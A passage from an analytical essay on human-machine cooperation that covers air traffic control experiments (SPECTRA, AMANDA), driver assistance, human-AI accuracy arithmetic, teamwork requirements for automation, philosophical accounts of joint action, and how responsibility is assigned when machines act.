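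A designer judging by joint performance might adopt proposed allocation, which had the fewest errors. But under Hoc's framework, the designer would first want to know who would catch SAINTEX's mistakes. The second approach seems wiser, since a rare failure could easily not occur in nine sessions with three pairs of controllers.

### When solving a conflict creates another

A device that solves conflicts between two aircraft can make matters worse when a third is nearby. In an invented example, AFR124 is flying east and BAW456 north at the same level, both at 8 nautical miles a minute. Each is 24 miles from the point where their routes cross, so both will reach it in three minutes. The controller has to keep aircraft at the same level at least 8 miles apart.

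DLH789 is also flying east at 8 miles a minute. It is 10 miles south of AFR124's route and 4 miles further back. It is 2,000 feet lower, but the controller plans to let it climb to the others' level over the next two minutes. On their present courses, it would stay 10.8 miles from AFR124 and come no closer than 9.9 miles to BAW456, so the climb looks safe.

The device detects a simple conflict between AFR124 and BAW456, and turns AFR124 30 degrees to the right so that it passes behind the other aircraft. This resolves their conflict, since they now pass 8.8 miles apart. But AFR124, moving south at 4 miles a minute, passes 1.3 miles from DLH789 after about 2.6 minutes, when DLH789 has just reached the same level.

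Turning AFR124 30 degrees to the left would have kept it the same 8.8 miles from BAW456 and taken it away from DLH789. The device had no basis for choosing the left turn because only the controller knew about the planned climb. A controller who reads the device's proposal has to give up the climb or find another way to separate the first pair, while one who doesn't read it may order the climb and create a new conflict.

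To prevent this sort of problem, SPECTRA V1 did not let SAINTEX take a conflict between two aircraft if the conflict interacted with any other flight. This rule works if the machine can detect the interaction, but the machine cannot take account of an instruction that the controller has not yet given. Debernard and colleagues similarly say that SAINTEX could hamper controllers, who might want to include another aircraft in the problem.

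### From allocating tasks to delegating functions

The next project, AMANDA, therefore let controllers delegate some of the functions within a task to STAR and keep the others. SPECTRA had allocated whole tasks, so that either the controller or SAINTEX dealt with a conflict from start to finish.

| Step in resolving a conflict | Task allocation with SAINTEX | Function delegation with STAR |
|---|---|---|
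| Define the problem | SAINTEX | Controllers, though STAR can add aircraft |
| Choose a strategy | SAINTEX | Controllers |
| Calculate the turn and its timing | SAINTEX | STAR or controllers |
| Send the instruction | SAINTEX | Controllers, or STAR if they delegate it |

In the invented case, the controller would put AFR124 and BAW456 in one cluster and enter the strategy "turn AFR124 behind BAW456", and STAR would calculate a path. If DLH789 already had clearance to climb, STAR would detect the new conflict and add DLH789 to the cluster as a warning. STAR does not choose a better strategy, but the controller could then choose a left turn instead, or handle DLH789 personally and tell STAR to ignore it. STAR also checks again just before it sends an instruction, so it could detect the conflict even if the controller had ordered the climb after the path was calculated.

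Before building STAR, the designers studied how controllers cooperate without a machine. In one experiment, two radar controllers and a planning controller managed the same traffic. The experimenters divided the aircraft between the radar controllers and barred each from instructing the other's aircraft, so the two had to cooperate on shared conflicts. Across six teams, controllers offered information without being asked in 58% of the coded exchanges and asked for it in 15%.

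When the controllers' pictures of the situation differed, one of them imposed a view in 58% of cases, accepted the other's view in 19% and negotiated in 23%. Most of the negotiation was about strategy. Debernard and colleagues note that people can negotiate with brief symbolic explanations, while a machine needs explicit ones, and that real negotiation was very difficult to build. It made sense to leave strategy to the controllers, who already negotiated it with each other.

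They also compared teams over time. One team exchanged a lot of information early and had few disagreements later, while another said little at first and had to resolve its differences close to the moment of conflict. This is consistent with the idea that an early common frame of reference reduces later interference. But a more skilful team might both talk earlier and disagree less, so the comparison does not show that talking early was the cause.

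### Testing AMANDA

Six professional controllers, in three pairs, then tested the finished system with twice the usual number of aircraft. Each pair spent two days on it, including training, and worked under three arrangements. In arrangement A, STAR was off and the controllers had only the common work space. In B, the planning controller defined the clusters and strategies, and the radar controller decided whether to accept STAR's solutions and delegate them. In C, the planning controller defined the clusters and the radar controller did the rest.

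The controllers rated C as significantly more demanding than A, but the differences between A and B and between B and C were not significant. With only six people, this kind of paired comparison usually reaches significance only if all six ratings differ in the same direction, so the test could easily have missed a real difference between A and B. Debernard and colleagues say that the sample was too small for reliable statistics.

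They judged B the best arrangement. The planning controllers had relatively little to do in A. In B they took on more of the preparation, while the radar controllers did about as much as before. In C, the radar controllers did even more than when STAR was off. Giving a person a machine to supervise can therefore increase that person's work. Here the effect depended on how the two people divided the supervision, which a comparison of one human and one machine would not have revealed.

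The controllers used STAR selectively. In B and C, they entered a strategy or a delayed instruction for 75% of clusters, and delegated 63% of those to STAR. They left only 24% of the delegated clusters, or about 11% of all clusters, entirely to STAR. Often they let STAR send the first turn but sent the aircraft back to its route themselves, because STAR waited for a gap of 12 nautical miles when the standard was 6. Debernard and colleagues take this as evidence that the controllers were monitoring the conflicts correctly. This behaviour differs from not reading SAINTEX's proposals, but it also suggests that STAR's margins were too cautious for the controllers.

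Function delegation allowed the machine to help with harder problems. Under arrangement B, the controllers left 45% of the delegated three-aircraft problems entirely to STAR, compared with 30% of the delegated two-aircraft problems. SAINTEX could not take three-aircraft problems.

The experiment does not show that delegating functions is better than allocating tasks, because no pair worked with SAINTEX on the same traffic. It is also unclear how much STAR added to the common work space. With STAR off, fuel consumption was lower in two thirds of cases, though only by 1 to 2%, and workload ratings were no higher. Debernard and colleagues conclude that AMANDA let controllers manage twice the normal traffic, but the controllers also did so in A, where the machine calculated nothing. They also found the interface awkward.

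Hoc saw the common work space as a way to support cooperation between agents. Hollnagel and Woods could regard the same screen as a good amplifier, since it helped the controllers carry out their own strategies. The comparison between A and B cannot be used to choose between these descriptions, because both imply that a well-designed screen helps and neither implies how much a program like STAR will add.

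### Warnings in cars

In air traffic control, a planning controller may have ten minutes to reconsider an allocation, but drivers often have less than a second. The lane-keeping device that Hoc, Mars and colleagues tested in 2006 acted when the car was 60 centimetres from the centre of the lane. A car 1.8 metres wide has 85 centimetres on each side when centred in a 3.5-metre lane, so it would be 25 centimetres from the line when the device acted. If it were drifting sideways at half a metre per second, its wheels would reach the line half a second later.

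Nobody can read a proposal or overrule an allocation in that time. The device has to signal the danger and the appropriate response at once, which may be a reason to move the steering wheel instead of making a noise. The device also leaves the steering to the driver, which in Hoc's terms is mutual control at the level of action. A system that steers the car continuously would take over a function, as STAR does when it sends an instruction. A driver who delegates steering could then become complacent, as the radar controllers may have, with much less time to recover.

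Hoc, Young and Blosseville applied the framework to such systems in *Cooperation between drivers and automation*. They objected that earlier models, including Sheridan and Verplank's levels, divided the work by task and mainly according to what the machine requires. They wanted to start from what the driver requires of a teammate. For example, a scale of automation can show that a device corrects the steering, but a driver also needs to know whether it will do so when there is a cyclist to avoid.

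The article uses the framework to interpret other researchers' findings and to suggest new studies. This can show that the framework organises the problems well, but testing its advice would require an experiment comparing a system built on that advice with an ordinary one. Fewer crashes would show that the advice was good without showing that the machine was a cooperative agent, because an engineer could follow the same advice while thinking of the device as a tool.

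### Human-AI pairs compared with AI alone

SPECTRA compared controllers who had a machine with controllers who did not. Woods's criterion is stricter and requires a good pair to also do better than the machine alone. Applying this test to SAINTEX would reveal little, since the machine alone would have left 30 of the 36 conflicts unresolved. The comparison matters more for modern AI systems, which can often do a whole task.

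*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of sixty years of work on human-AI collaboration, describes a pattern from meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. People working with AI tend to do worse than the AI alone when the task is to make a judgment or decision, but the combination tends to do better when the task is to create content or formulate a problem.

The losses can arise when a person cannot tell whose answer is right. Suppose a doctor reads 80% of scans correctly and an AI 90%, each scan has only two possible answers, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 72% of scans and both are wrong on 2%. They disagree on the other 26%, with the AI right on 18% and the doctor on 8%. If the doctor picks at random when they disagree, the pair is right on 72% plus half of 26%, or 85%, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the AI alone.

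To beat the AI, the doctor has to choose correctly in more than 69% of the disagreements (18 divided by 26). Always siding with the AI gives exactly that figure, so the doctor can improve on the AI only by recognising some of the cases where it is wrong. The nurses in the experiment by Morey, Rayo and Woods were poor at this.

SPECTRA's controllers did not face this problem in the same form, because they and SAINTEX divided the conflicts between them and nobody had to choose between two answers to every case. The controllers still had to decide which conflicts to give away, but the machine's limits were clear and they knew them in advance. This may partly explain why a primitive machine helped them, while a person working with a much more capable one can do worse than the machine alone.

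Tong concludes that collaboration succeeds when the AI first explains itself, human and AI then adapt to each other, and they finally reach a shared understanding of the task and of who does what. This closely resembles Hoc's common frame of reference. But Tong also concludes that lasting gains come when the AI works as an internal part of the person's thinking, so that the two form a single agency. That is closer to Hollnagel and Woods's view. The pattern in the experiments fits either description. It depends on how often people recognise the AI's mistakes, which researchers can measure without deciding whether the AI is a partner or part of the person's thinking.

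A better AI makes the test harder to pass. If its accuracy in the scan example rises from 90% to 97% while the doctor's stays at 80%, they disagree on about 22% of scans. The AI is right on most of these, and the doctor is right on the rest, which make up only 2.4% of all scans. The doctor now has to choose correctly in about 89% of disagreements just to match the AI, and has fewer examples of the AI's mistakes to learn from.

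## What a machine would need to be a team member

In the scan example, the doctor has to find the AI's mistakes without help. A human colleague who was unsure about a scan would usually say so, and would look again if the doctor asked. Hoc's definition of cooperation doesn't require this. Anti-lock brakes barely meet his two conditions, but few drivers would call them a teammate. Calling a machine a partner implies that others can count on it to keep cooperating as the work changes, even in ways nobody planned for.

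### The requirements

Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, started from what people need in order to work together. They named four requirements:

- The participants enter into a "Basic Compact", an agreement to work together and prevent breakdowns in coordination. It is often unspoken.
- They can predict each other's actions well enough to plan their own.
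- They can redirect each other as conditions and priorities change.
- They maintain common ground, meaning the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share.

Common ground closely resembles Hoc's common frame of reference, and the middle two requirements overlap with know-how-to-cooperate. The compact, which is new, typically requires people to relax short-term goals for the sake of longer-term ones. They may share these longer-term goals, like a relay team, or hold them individually, like motorists who each want to get home safely. They have to keep renewing the compact, and anyone who wants to leave has to signal this to the others. A driver rushing someone to hospital, for example, may turn on the hazard lights to warn other drivers not to expect normal behaviour.

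Two years earlier, Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had asked for less. They wanted designers to give automated agents two properties from the start, neither of which requires the machine to agree to anything. Observability means that users can see what the machine is doing and what it will do next, relative to the state of the process. Directability means that users can easily redirect the machine when they see a need to intervene.

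Woods co-wrote both papers as well as the 2005 book that treats human and machine as one unit. He seems to have seen no conflict between calling the machine an agent and treating it as part of a joint system. He and Christoffersen wanted to improve the performance of the "joint system" by turning "machine agents" into team players. They argued that many joint systems work adequately only because people make up for uncommunicative machines.

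### Behaviour or commitment?

A machine might meet each requirement just by behaving in the right way, or it might also need to be committed to the joint task. A committed person keeps going when stopping would be easier, and owes the others some warning before leaving.

A machine's predictability depends only on its behaviour. Simple machines can be more predictable than people, and Klein and colleagues observed that people quickly hand over tasks to simple mechanisms whose workings they can see. People are more reluctant to trust complex agents, and an agent that adapts to its user may become harder to predict. If a cruise control learns to keep a longer gap in the rain, a driver who is used to the old gap will misjudge when it will brake. Team members must also be able to predict each other, so the machine has to predict the person, which is much harder.

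Directability does not require commitment to users either. Klein and colleagues describe "policies", rules that limit what an agent may do and that people can change while it is running. An operator might forbid a delivery robot to use the lifts during a fire drill. Policies work even without the cooperation of the component they control. Among people, though, being easy to redirect is not always a virtue, because a good colleague sometimes objects to an order. Klein and colleagues also want agents to be able to negotiate goals.

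Common ground takes more work to establish. During an army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, an important event appeared on a large shared display, and the brigade commander could not tell whether a staff officer had noticed it, so he phoned to check. The display gave both men access to the information, but the commander also needed to know that the officer had seen it. A machine can help by asking for an acknowledgement, as pilots and soldiers do over a noisy radio. This exchange is still only behaviour, and it can fail as it does among people, who may press "confirm" out of habit.

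A machine also has to make trouble noticeable before it fails. Klein and colleagues give an aviation example of the camouflage Bainbridge described, in which the automation compensates for ice on the wings and so hides the problem. Alarms set at a fixed threshold are the usual remedy, but they tend to sound too early or too late.

For example, suppose an autopilot can apply at most 20 units of correction, and an alarm sounds at 15. If ice builds up slowly and the correction needed rises by half a unit a minute, the crew get ten minutes' warning before the autopilot reaches its limit. If it rises by four units a minute, they get 75 seconds. A gust that briefly requires 16 units sets off the alarm when nothing is wrong. A better alarm would sound when the current trend would reach the limit within four minutes. It would sound at 18 units in the slow case and at 4 in the fast one, so the crew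 would have four minutes to prepare in both. It would need to average out the gusts, which would delay the warning a little, but it would not need any commitment to the crew.

The compact seems to require commitment, because Klein and colleagues say that agents must "understand and accept" the joint goals and signal when they are unable or unwilling to take part fully. A robot can easily signal that it is unable to continue, when its battery is low, for example, but it is less clear what it would mean for a robot to be unwilling.

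The earlier example of a robot and a person carrying a table illustrates the difference. When the person puts down one end to open a door, the robot needs to wait, even if it has a delivery to make elsewhere. A designer could program it to wait up to two minutes, then announce that it is leaving, lower its end and go. The robot would then meet the literal terms of the compact, because it would put a joint goal ahead of its own schedule and signal before dropping out. But if the person tripped and was hurt, a human partner would abandon the schedule and help, even though nobody had mentioned accidents when they agreed to move the table. The robot would still wait two minutes, announce that it was leaving and go.

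In practice, commitment matters most in situations the parties did not discuss. This doesn't prove that commitment requires a particular inner state, since a machine with broad enough training might also stop and help. But the machine's partner cannot check every such situation in advance. If the machine were a person, the partner would rely on their agreement to cover the situations they had not checked.

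Klein and colleagues thought in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable automation could fully enter into such a compact. They imagined that some agents might eventually be team members the way a young child or a novice can be, taking language literally and missing nuances. Conversational programs have since become much better at understanding indirect requests. That makes it easier to reach an agreement with a machine, but the machine may not keep it, because a program can write "I'll wait for you" without having any mechanism that makes it wait.

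### Modelling the partner

Hollnagel and Woods raised the more basic objection in 2005 that artefacts are poor models of their users and therefore cannot adapt to them well. Klein and colleagues had required agents to recognise whether a partner is having trouble and to understand the meaning of a pause or a sudden change of pace. They reported that few agents were even intended to read such signals. They also cited Woods and Charles Billings's view that people and machines will always differ in their ability to coordinate, which will always make human-agent teams difficult to design.

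The objection was based partly on how little information a machine received about its user. A program that registers only key presses cannot tell a pause for thought from a coffee break. This reason has become weaker. *Interacting with Machines* (Schmidt and Loidolt, 2023) describes work by Clodic and colleagues on a robot that keeps separate models of itself and its human partner, and chooses its actions using its estimate of the partner's intentions, knowledge and skills. A language model can also accept an explanation in ordinary words. A controller could tell it that northbound traffic is staying low because of a storm, which STAR could receive only if somebody entered it in the right form.

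But more information does not guarantee a good model. Tong divides the shared understanding a team needs into four parts, covering the task, the equipment, the members' abilities and how they divide the work. A user's request may reveal a lot about the task but very little about the user's abilities. A machine that misjudges those abilities may adapt in a harmful way.

The scan example shows roughly how accurate the guess has to be. The doctor and the AI were both right on 72 scans in 100, the AI alone on 18 and the doctor alone on 8. Suppose the AI has a model of the doctor and defers when the model indicates that the doctor is more likely to be right. Suppose also that it defers on 4 of the 8 scans that only the doctor got right and on 3 of the 18 that only the AI got right. The pair then gets 72 + 4 + 15 = 91 scans right, one more than the AI would alone.

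If the AI's accuracy rises to 97% while its model of the doctor stays the same, only the AI is right on 19.4 scans in 100, and only the doctor on 2.4. If the AI gives way at the same rates as before, the pair gains 1.2 correct scans but loses 3.2, so it gets about 95 right, two fewer than the AI would alone. To break even, the AI would have to give way on only about one in sixteen of the scans where it alone is right, instead of one in six.

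This fits Johnson and Vera's (2019) claim that more intelligent systems need more collaborative skill, which they admit seems counterintuitive. In the example, the AI's greater skill at reading scans makes a mediocre model of its partner harmful. The objection that artefacts model their users poorly therefore still matters, though "poorly" has to mean too poorly for the decision at hand. To test the objection, a researcher would compare an adaptive machine with the same machine with the adaptation switched off. Counting how often the machine predicts the user correctly would not be enough. If a doctor accepts 90% of an AI's suggestions, a program that always predicts acceptance will be right 90% of the time and still be useless for deciding when to give way.

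### When people feel part of a team

People may regard a machine as a teammate even if it has no model of them. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) tested this with 56 students. Each student ranked twelve items, including a flashlight, a quart of water and a pistol, by their importance for surviving in a desert. They then exchanged information about each item with a computer and made a final ranking.

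Nass and colleagues told half the students that they belonged to the "blue team" with a "blue computer", and the other half that each was a "blue individual" working with a "green computer". Within each group, they told half that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the rest that only their own work would count. The computer presented identical information in every condition.

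The team label had no significant effect, but the shared evaluation did. Students who expected to be evaluated jointly with the computer felt more like part of a team, saw themselves as more similar to the computer, and rated its information as better and friendlier. They also moved their final rankings closer to the computer's. Based on the published statistics, the shared evaluation accounted for about 17% of the variation in how far students conformed, after allowing for the label.

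Nass and colleagues concluded that being in a team with a computer has the same effects as being in one with a human. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because no participant worked with a human, so the comparison depends on earlier studies of human groups. The experiment also doesn't rule out an effect of the team label, because with 28 students on each side of that comparison, it could have missed a moderate effect.

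The conformity is more worrying than Nass and colleagues suggest. The computer produced its ranking by reordering the student's own according to a fixed rule, for instance by moving the second item to fifth. Students who felt they were on a team gave this ranking more weight, even though it was not based on any knowledge of deserts. A designer could use the same method to make people accept a machine's advice more readily without improving the advice, which would increase the risk of complacency.

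Later research also found limits to the similarity. In an experiment by Aharoni and Fridlund (2006), people showed more interpersonal behaviour towards an interviewer they were told was human, and seemed to try harder to engage or appease it.

Nass himself became doubtful about robot teammates. *Cybernetic Models of Existing and Proposed Human-Robot Interaction Structures* draws on a 2007 article in which he and Victoria Groom criticized robotics researchers for making the "robot teammate" a guiding goal without properly considering what people need from one. Groom and Nass argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so they may be untrustworthy, and human teams will reject them.

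The two positions are compatible. The students spent less than an hour with a computer that made no demands on them, while a robot on a rescue team would have many chances to fail its teammates. The 2007 argument is more persuasive about mental models, because a robot that misjudges what a colleague knows will give the wrong help. The need for a sense of self is less obvious, since a shepherd can depend on a dog for years without deciding whether the dog has one.

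### The case for "supertools"

If a feeling of teamwork can make people too trusting, designers might do better to avoid the idea of machines as teammates. Tong reports that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman wants designers to describe machines as "powerful tool-like appliances and tele-operated devices", or supertools, rather than as intelligent teammates. Shneiderman believes that this language encourages designs that are predictable and make clear who is responsible.

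Tong traces the disagreement to the early 1960s. In 1960, J. C. R. Licklider hoped that people would think with a computer as they would with a colleague whose abilities supplement their own. Two years later, Douglas Engelbart described computers as part of a system for extending human intellect, together with language, methods and training. Tong calls Licklider's vision a partnership of equals, but Licklider had people set goals and judge results while the computer did the routine work. Such a machine would play little part in negotiating goals, so Licklider's "colleague" was closer to Engelbart's tool than Tong's contrast suggests.

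Shneiderman mainly argues that automation and human control are separate dimensions, so more of one need not mean less of the other, and that good designs have a lot of both. Tong gives the example of a digital camera, which measures the light and stabilises the image automatically while the photographer keeps control of the picture.

The camera is a favourable case because photographers can look at the result and take the picture again. An air traffic controller cannot take back a turn that an aircraft has already made. Dynamic situations also limit how much control a person has time to use. If a program makes 300 decisions an hour and a person needs 20 seconds to check each one, checking an hour's decisions would take 100 minutes. Even with a button to reverse any decision, the person could not control many of them in practice. They would have to set limits in advance, as with the policies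 of Klein and colleagues, and the machine would have to flag the cases that need attention.

A supertool of this kind would need to be observable and directable, as Christoffersen and Woods asked of a team player. Much of the dispute is therefore about words. But Klein and colleagues criticised the advice to make automation barely noticeable, because they thought people need to understand the machine as an agent that takes part in the work. Pilots who think of the autopilot as an agent rather than an appliance may ask what it is about to do, instead of looking only at where the aircraft is. Pilots of highly automated aircraft have often been unable to answer that question.

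Shneiderman's warning is most convincing where the word "teammate" leads users to expect more than the machine can do. For example, a struggling user may expect help from a program that cannot recognise the struggle. The word "tool" can also mislead, since users may assume that a tool does nothing until somebody uses it. Designers can avoid both problems by telling users specifically what the machine will do without being asked.

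### Shared intention

Philosophers have tried to say what distinguishes acting together from acting side by side. Michael Bratman's account has had the most influence on robotics. In Schmidt and Loidolt's summary of how researchers use it, two agents act together if they share a goal, intend to act towards it, and have common knowledge of each other's goals, intentions and actions.

Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance*, add two conditions from Bratman. The partners' contributions have to fit together, and each partner has to intend the result. If two people make hollandaise sauce but one is helping only at gunpoint, their actions may fit together perfectly without being a joint action.

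STAR's calculations fit the controllers' strategies, but whether STAR intends to keep the aircraft apart depends on what an intention is. Donald Davidson thought that intentions require a network of connected beliefs. To intend to pour coffee, for example, a person must understand that coffee is a liquid and that liquids can be poured. John Searle thought that intentions also require consciousness, which he considered a biological phenomenon like digestion. STAR has no intentions on either view.

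Strasser and Wilby reject both. They point out that infants and some animals seem able to take part in joint actions without Davidson's network of beliefs. Davidson's sharp division also rules out children acquiring the ability gradually. These are good arguments against Davidson, but they do not apply to Searle, because infants and animals are alive and presumably conscious. Against Searle, Strasser and Wilby argue that the way living things are agents may be only one of several. This gives reason to doubt his conclusion, but it is not evidence that any machine is an agent in another way.

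One proposal adds a category, minimal joint action, between using a tool and acting with another person. In minimal joint action, the human and the machine meet different conditions. This asymmetry is useful because a person can contribute a full intention while the machine contributes something less. It also leads to an asymmetric view of moral responsibility.

Strasser and Wilby's "AI-stance" is a way of predicting what such a machine will do. Daniel Dennett distinguished the design stance, in which one predicts that a thing will behave as its designer planned, from the intentional stance, in which one predicts its behaviour from beliefs and desires. Dennett was prepared to take the intentional stance towards a chess computer. Strasser and Wilby think this works only within the domain the machine was designed for. Saying that the program "wants" to protect its queen helps to predict its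 next move, but not what it will do if the building catches fire. A general-purpose language model's domain is much vaguer than a chess program's, so its users may not notice when they have left it.

### Four kinds of partnership

Schmidt and Loidolt doubt that minimal conditions are enough for full partnership. They distinguish four kinds of interaction, mainly by whether human and machine share a goal and whether people have fully anticipated what the machine can do. Hoc's definition of cooperation also covers what they call "coordination".

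| Schmidt and Loidolt's term | Shared goal? | Machine's behaviour fully anticipated? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | No | Sometimes | A delivery robot and a pedestrian make way for each other |
| Collaboration | Yes, set by the human | Yes | SAINTEX takes over a simple conflict by fixed rules |
| Cooperation | Yes, set by the human | No | A guard uses a program that has learned to recognise faces |
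| Social partnership | Not necessarily | Does not decide the matter | Two people carry a table |

Klein and colleagues require team members to be predictable. This is almost the opposite of how the first three rows could be read, which is that a machine gets closer to being a partner as its behaviour becomes harder to anticipate. The two positions differ partly in whose predictions they consider. Schmidt and Loidolt ask what the developers anticipated, whereas a teammate needs to predict the machine while working with it. The guard may know from experience that the program struggles with faces in poor light, even though its developers cannot explain which features it uses.

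Social partnership depends on what the partners are. Schmidt and Loidolt take from Kant the idea of an "end in itself", something with a value beyond its usefulness to others. People can sometimes use their partners for their own purposes, but not all the time. A social partner must therefore be something one could treat as an end in itself, and Schmidt and Loidolt hold that a user's feelings cannot give a machine this status. On this view, the students in Nass's experiment felt they had a partner but were mistaken.

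Schmidt and Loidolt's second argument concerns commitment. They think only one of the theories of joint action they review, Bratman's, is suitable for modelling in a machine, because it defines joint action by the content of the agents' intentions. The others appeal to a special "we" mode of intending, joint commitment, emotional ties or a direct awareness of other minds, all of which they think require conscious experience. A machine could imitate the outward signs of commitment, but without feelings and desires it would lack the inner affirmation that goes with a human promise.

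This is plausible for friendship but less so for work. A company has no feelings, yet it can promise to deliver a part by Friday, and its customers can plan around the promise. Schmidt and Loidolt could reply that the company consists of conscious people who make the promise and keep it. That is fair, but it suggests that a machine might also take part in a commitment that people stand behind, for example if its operator guarantees that it will not leave a job halfway through.

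Schmidt and Loidolt draw a similar distinction between trust and reliance. People rely on a hammer to be heavy enough, but trust a friend to have good intentions. They would reserve "trust" for conscious partners and speak of a machine's reliability, though they doubt that engineers will change their vocabulary. The distinction is useful in practice, for example when a nurse has to decide whether to rely on an alarm. She can look up how often it has been right. A friendly voice might make her trust the alarm more, but it isn't evidence of the alarm's accuracy.

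In most control rooms and cockpits, reliability and the behavioural requirements matter more than social partnership. A crew has most of what it needs if it knows what the autopilot is doing, can redirect it and gets early warning of trouble, whether or not the autopilot is an end in itself. Social partnership becomes important when people expect loyalty from a machine or feel they owe it loyalty.

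### What researchers now call a team

Most experiments on human-AI teams use the word "team" much more loosely. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 53 papers containing 54 experimental studies and classified the studies by how team members depended on each other, divided roles, shared leadership and communicated. Five types accounted for 42 of the studies.

| Type | Studies | How the members work | Example |
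|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | An AI makes a recommendation, then a human decides | Labelling pictures of dogs and everyday objects |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more members with different roles share leadership | An AI navigator, a human pilot and a human photographer on a reconnaissance flight |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | A human leads an AI in back-and-forth work that requires both | Preparing orders in a cooking game |
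| Paired equanimity | 4 | A human and an AI do the same job and share leadership | Scoring goals in a video game |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more members do the same job and share leadership | Agreeing on answers in a quiz |

The most common type is essentially the computer consultant that Woods criticised in 1985. Hughes and Habli find it hard to explain how such an AI is more than a tool, because the human makes every final decision and could do the whole task alone.

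A widely used definition also requires team members to have "unique and complementary capabilities". Hughes and Habli calculate that a strict reading would exclude 25 studies, or 46% of the total. These are the studies of AI assistants, which would count as tools, and of both kinds of equanimity team, whose members have interchangeable roles. Excluding the AI assistants is reasonable, and would alone remove 18 studies, or a third. But excluding the equanimity teams counts against the definition, because two rowers with identical skills are still a team, and redundancy and mutual control depend on overlapping skills.

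The exact figures depend on judgment, because one of the two authors did all the coding and had to adapt categories that psychologists designed for human teams. The search also covered only papers that use the phrase "human-AI team" or a close variant. Even so, the variety makes it risky to combine results. A finding about how to share leadership in a video game is unlikely to help a radiologist who receives one recommendation per scan.

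The AI advised others in 32 of the 54 studies and managed others in two, while humans managed in 20 and advised in four. None of the studies involved negotiation, although Klein and colleagues had listed goal negotiation among the things a team player must be able to do. Hughes and Habli define negotiation as parties in conflict trying to reach agreement. This excludes discussion between partners who already share an objective, so the count may have missed some milder bargaining.

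## The objection that calling machines agents hides who is responsible

In two of the experiments that Hughes and Habli reviewed, an AI managed the other members of the team. If a team like that made a costly mistake outside the laboratory, somebody would have to answer for it, and a program could not. Shneiderman worries that the word "teammate" obscures who is responsible, and one can make the same complaint about "agent". As an argument, it has two premises and a conclusion:

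1. Agents are normally answerable for what they do.
2. Machines cannot answer for anything.
3. So anyone who calls a machine an agent moves responsibility for its actions to something that cannot bear it, or to nobody.

### Testing the premises

Moral agents are normally answerable for what they do, but minimal agents, such as guide dogs, are not. *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) describes several grades of agency between the two and applies them to an automated car.

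| Kind of agency | What the agent can do, at least within a limited domain | Does an automated car have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Pursue goals in a way that responds to its surroundings | Yes, it finds its way to a destination |
| Principled | Pursue goals within rules | Yes, it keeps to the traffic rules |
| Supervised and deferential | Do so under an authority who can stop it or take over | Yes, the authority is the driver or the engineers |
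| Responsible | Understand criticism, and defend or change its actions in reply | No |

The argument uses "agent" in two senses. Its first premise is true only of responsible agents, because only they are answerable. But Hoc's definition of cooperation does not require responsible agency, so the conclusion applies to Hoc's claims only if "agent" is used in a less demanding sense.

Whether machines can answer for what they do depends on what answering involves. Cañas (2022), in *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents*, notes that Spanish has a single word for accountability, responsibility and liability. He takes accountability to mean mainly the ability to explain one's behaviour. Machines have some of this ability. A car's log can show that the brakes came on because the radar detected an object 20 metres ahead. Language models can also defend a decision or revise it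 when somebody objects, which looks like part of what Nyholm required in 2017. But a car has no money to pay for the damage it causes, and punishing it would achieve nothing. The second premise is therefore true in the senses that matter most to an injured person.

The conclusion would not follow even if both premises were true, because one party can be responsible without relieving another of responsibility. If a dog bites a postman, people say that the dog did it and still expect the owner to pay. Strasser (2021), in *Distributed responsibility in human–machine interactions*, similarly doubts that responsibility can be divided like a pizza, where the size of each slice depends on how many people share it.

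The objection still has some force as a claim about how people react to words. Someone who reads "The system discharged the patient" may think they know who did it, and so not ask who set the threshold for discharge or who decided that no doctor needed to check. However, the sentence would hide those people's responsibility just as much if its writer thought of the system as a tool.

### Functions without roles

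Hoc and Serge Debernard dealt with responsibility in 2002 by distinguishing roles from tasks and functions. A role combines an activity with responsibility for it. They held that a machine can have authority but no responsibility, so designers can give it tasks and functions but not roles. STAR, for example, can have the function of calculating a turn and the authority to send it to the aircraft, but not the role of radar controller. A co-pilot who flies an approach has a role and must answer for how the approach went.

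This meets the charge that Hoc's framework makes machines responsible, because it explicitly rules that out. It does so by conceding that machines cannot answer for what they do. The machine never owes its partner an account of its actions, so the cooperation is less equal than the word suggests. Hoc can accept this, since he had already said that the symmetry in his definition could be only partly satisfied.

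The distinction also leaves a gap, because it rules out the machine as the responsible party without identifying who is responsible. Suppose the managers of a centre give a machine four of a controller's five functions. The controller presumably remains responsible for all five but has authority over only one. This seems fair if the controller chose to delegate the functions and can take them back, just as a head chef is responsible for a sauce that an assistant made. It seems unfair under SPECTRA's automatic allocation, where the controller could not take a conflict back from SAINTEX. Hoc and Debernard's rule therefore needs a further condition, that anyone who keeps the responsibility also keeps enough authority to affect the result.

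### The double bind

The double bind that Woods described in 1985 arises when this condition fails. He predicted that if people could only accept or reject the computer consultant's solutions, some would always reject them, perhaps by finding or inventing reasons to think the machine unreliable. Others would give up their own judgement and never override the machine, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them.

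A simple model shows how both reactions can come from the same situation. Suppose there are two possible treatments, and the machine recommends one while the doctor prefers the other. Let *p* be the probability, in the doctor's opinion, that the machine is wrong. Let *a* be the blame for accepting a wrong recommendation and *r* the blame for rejecting a right one. A doctor who wants to minimise expected blame should reject the recommendation if

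*p* × *a* > (1 − *p*) × *r*, or equivalently *p* > *r* / (*a* + *r*).

If following a wrong recommendation harms the patient as much as rejecting a right one, the doctor should reject a recommendation whenever the chance that it is wrong is above 50%. But if the hospital blames doctors ten times as much for rejecting a right recommendation as for following a wrong one, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 91%, and a doctor who is 80% sure that the machine is wrong will still follow it. If another hospital has an equally accurate machine but blames doctors ten times as much for following a wrong recommendation, the threshold falls to about 9%, and doctors will reject many recommendations that they think are probably right.

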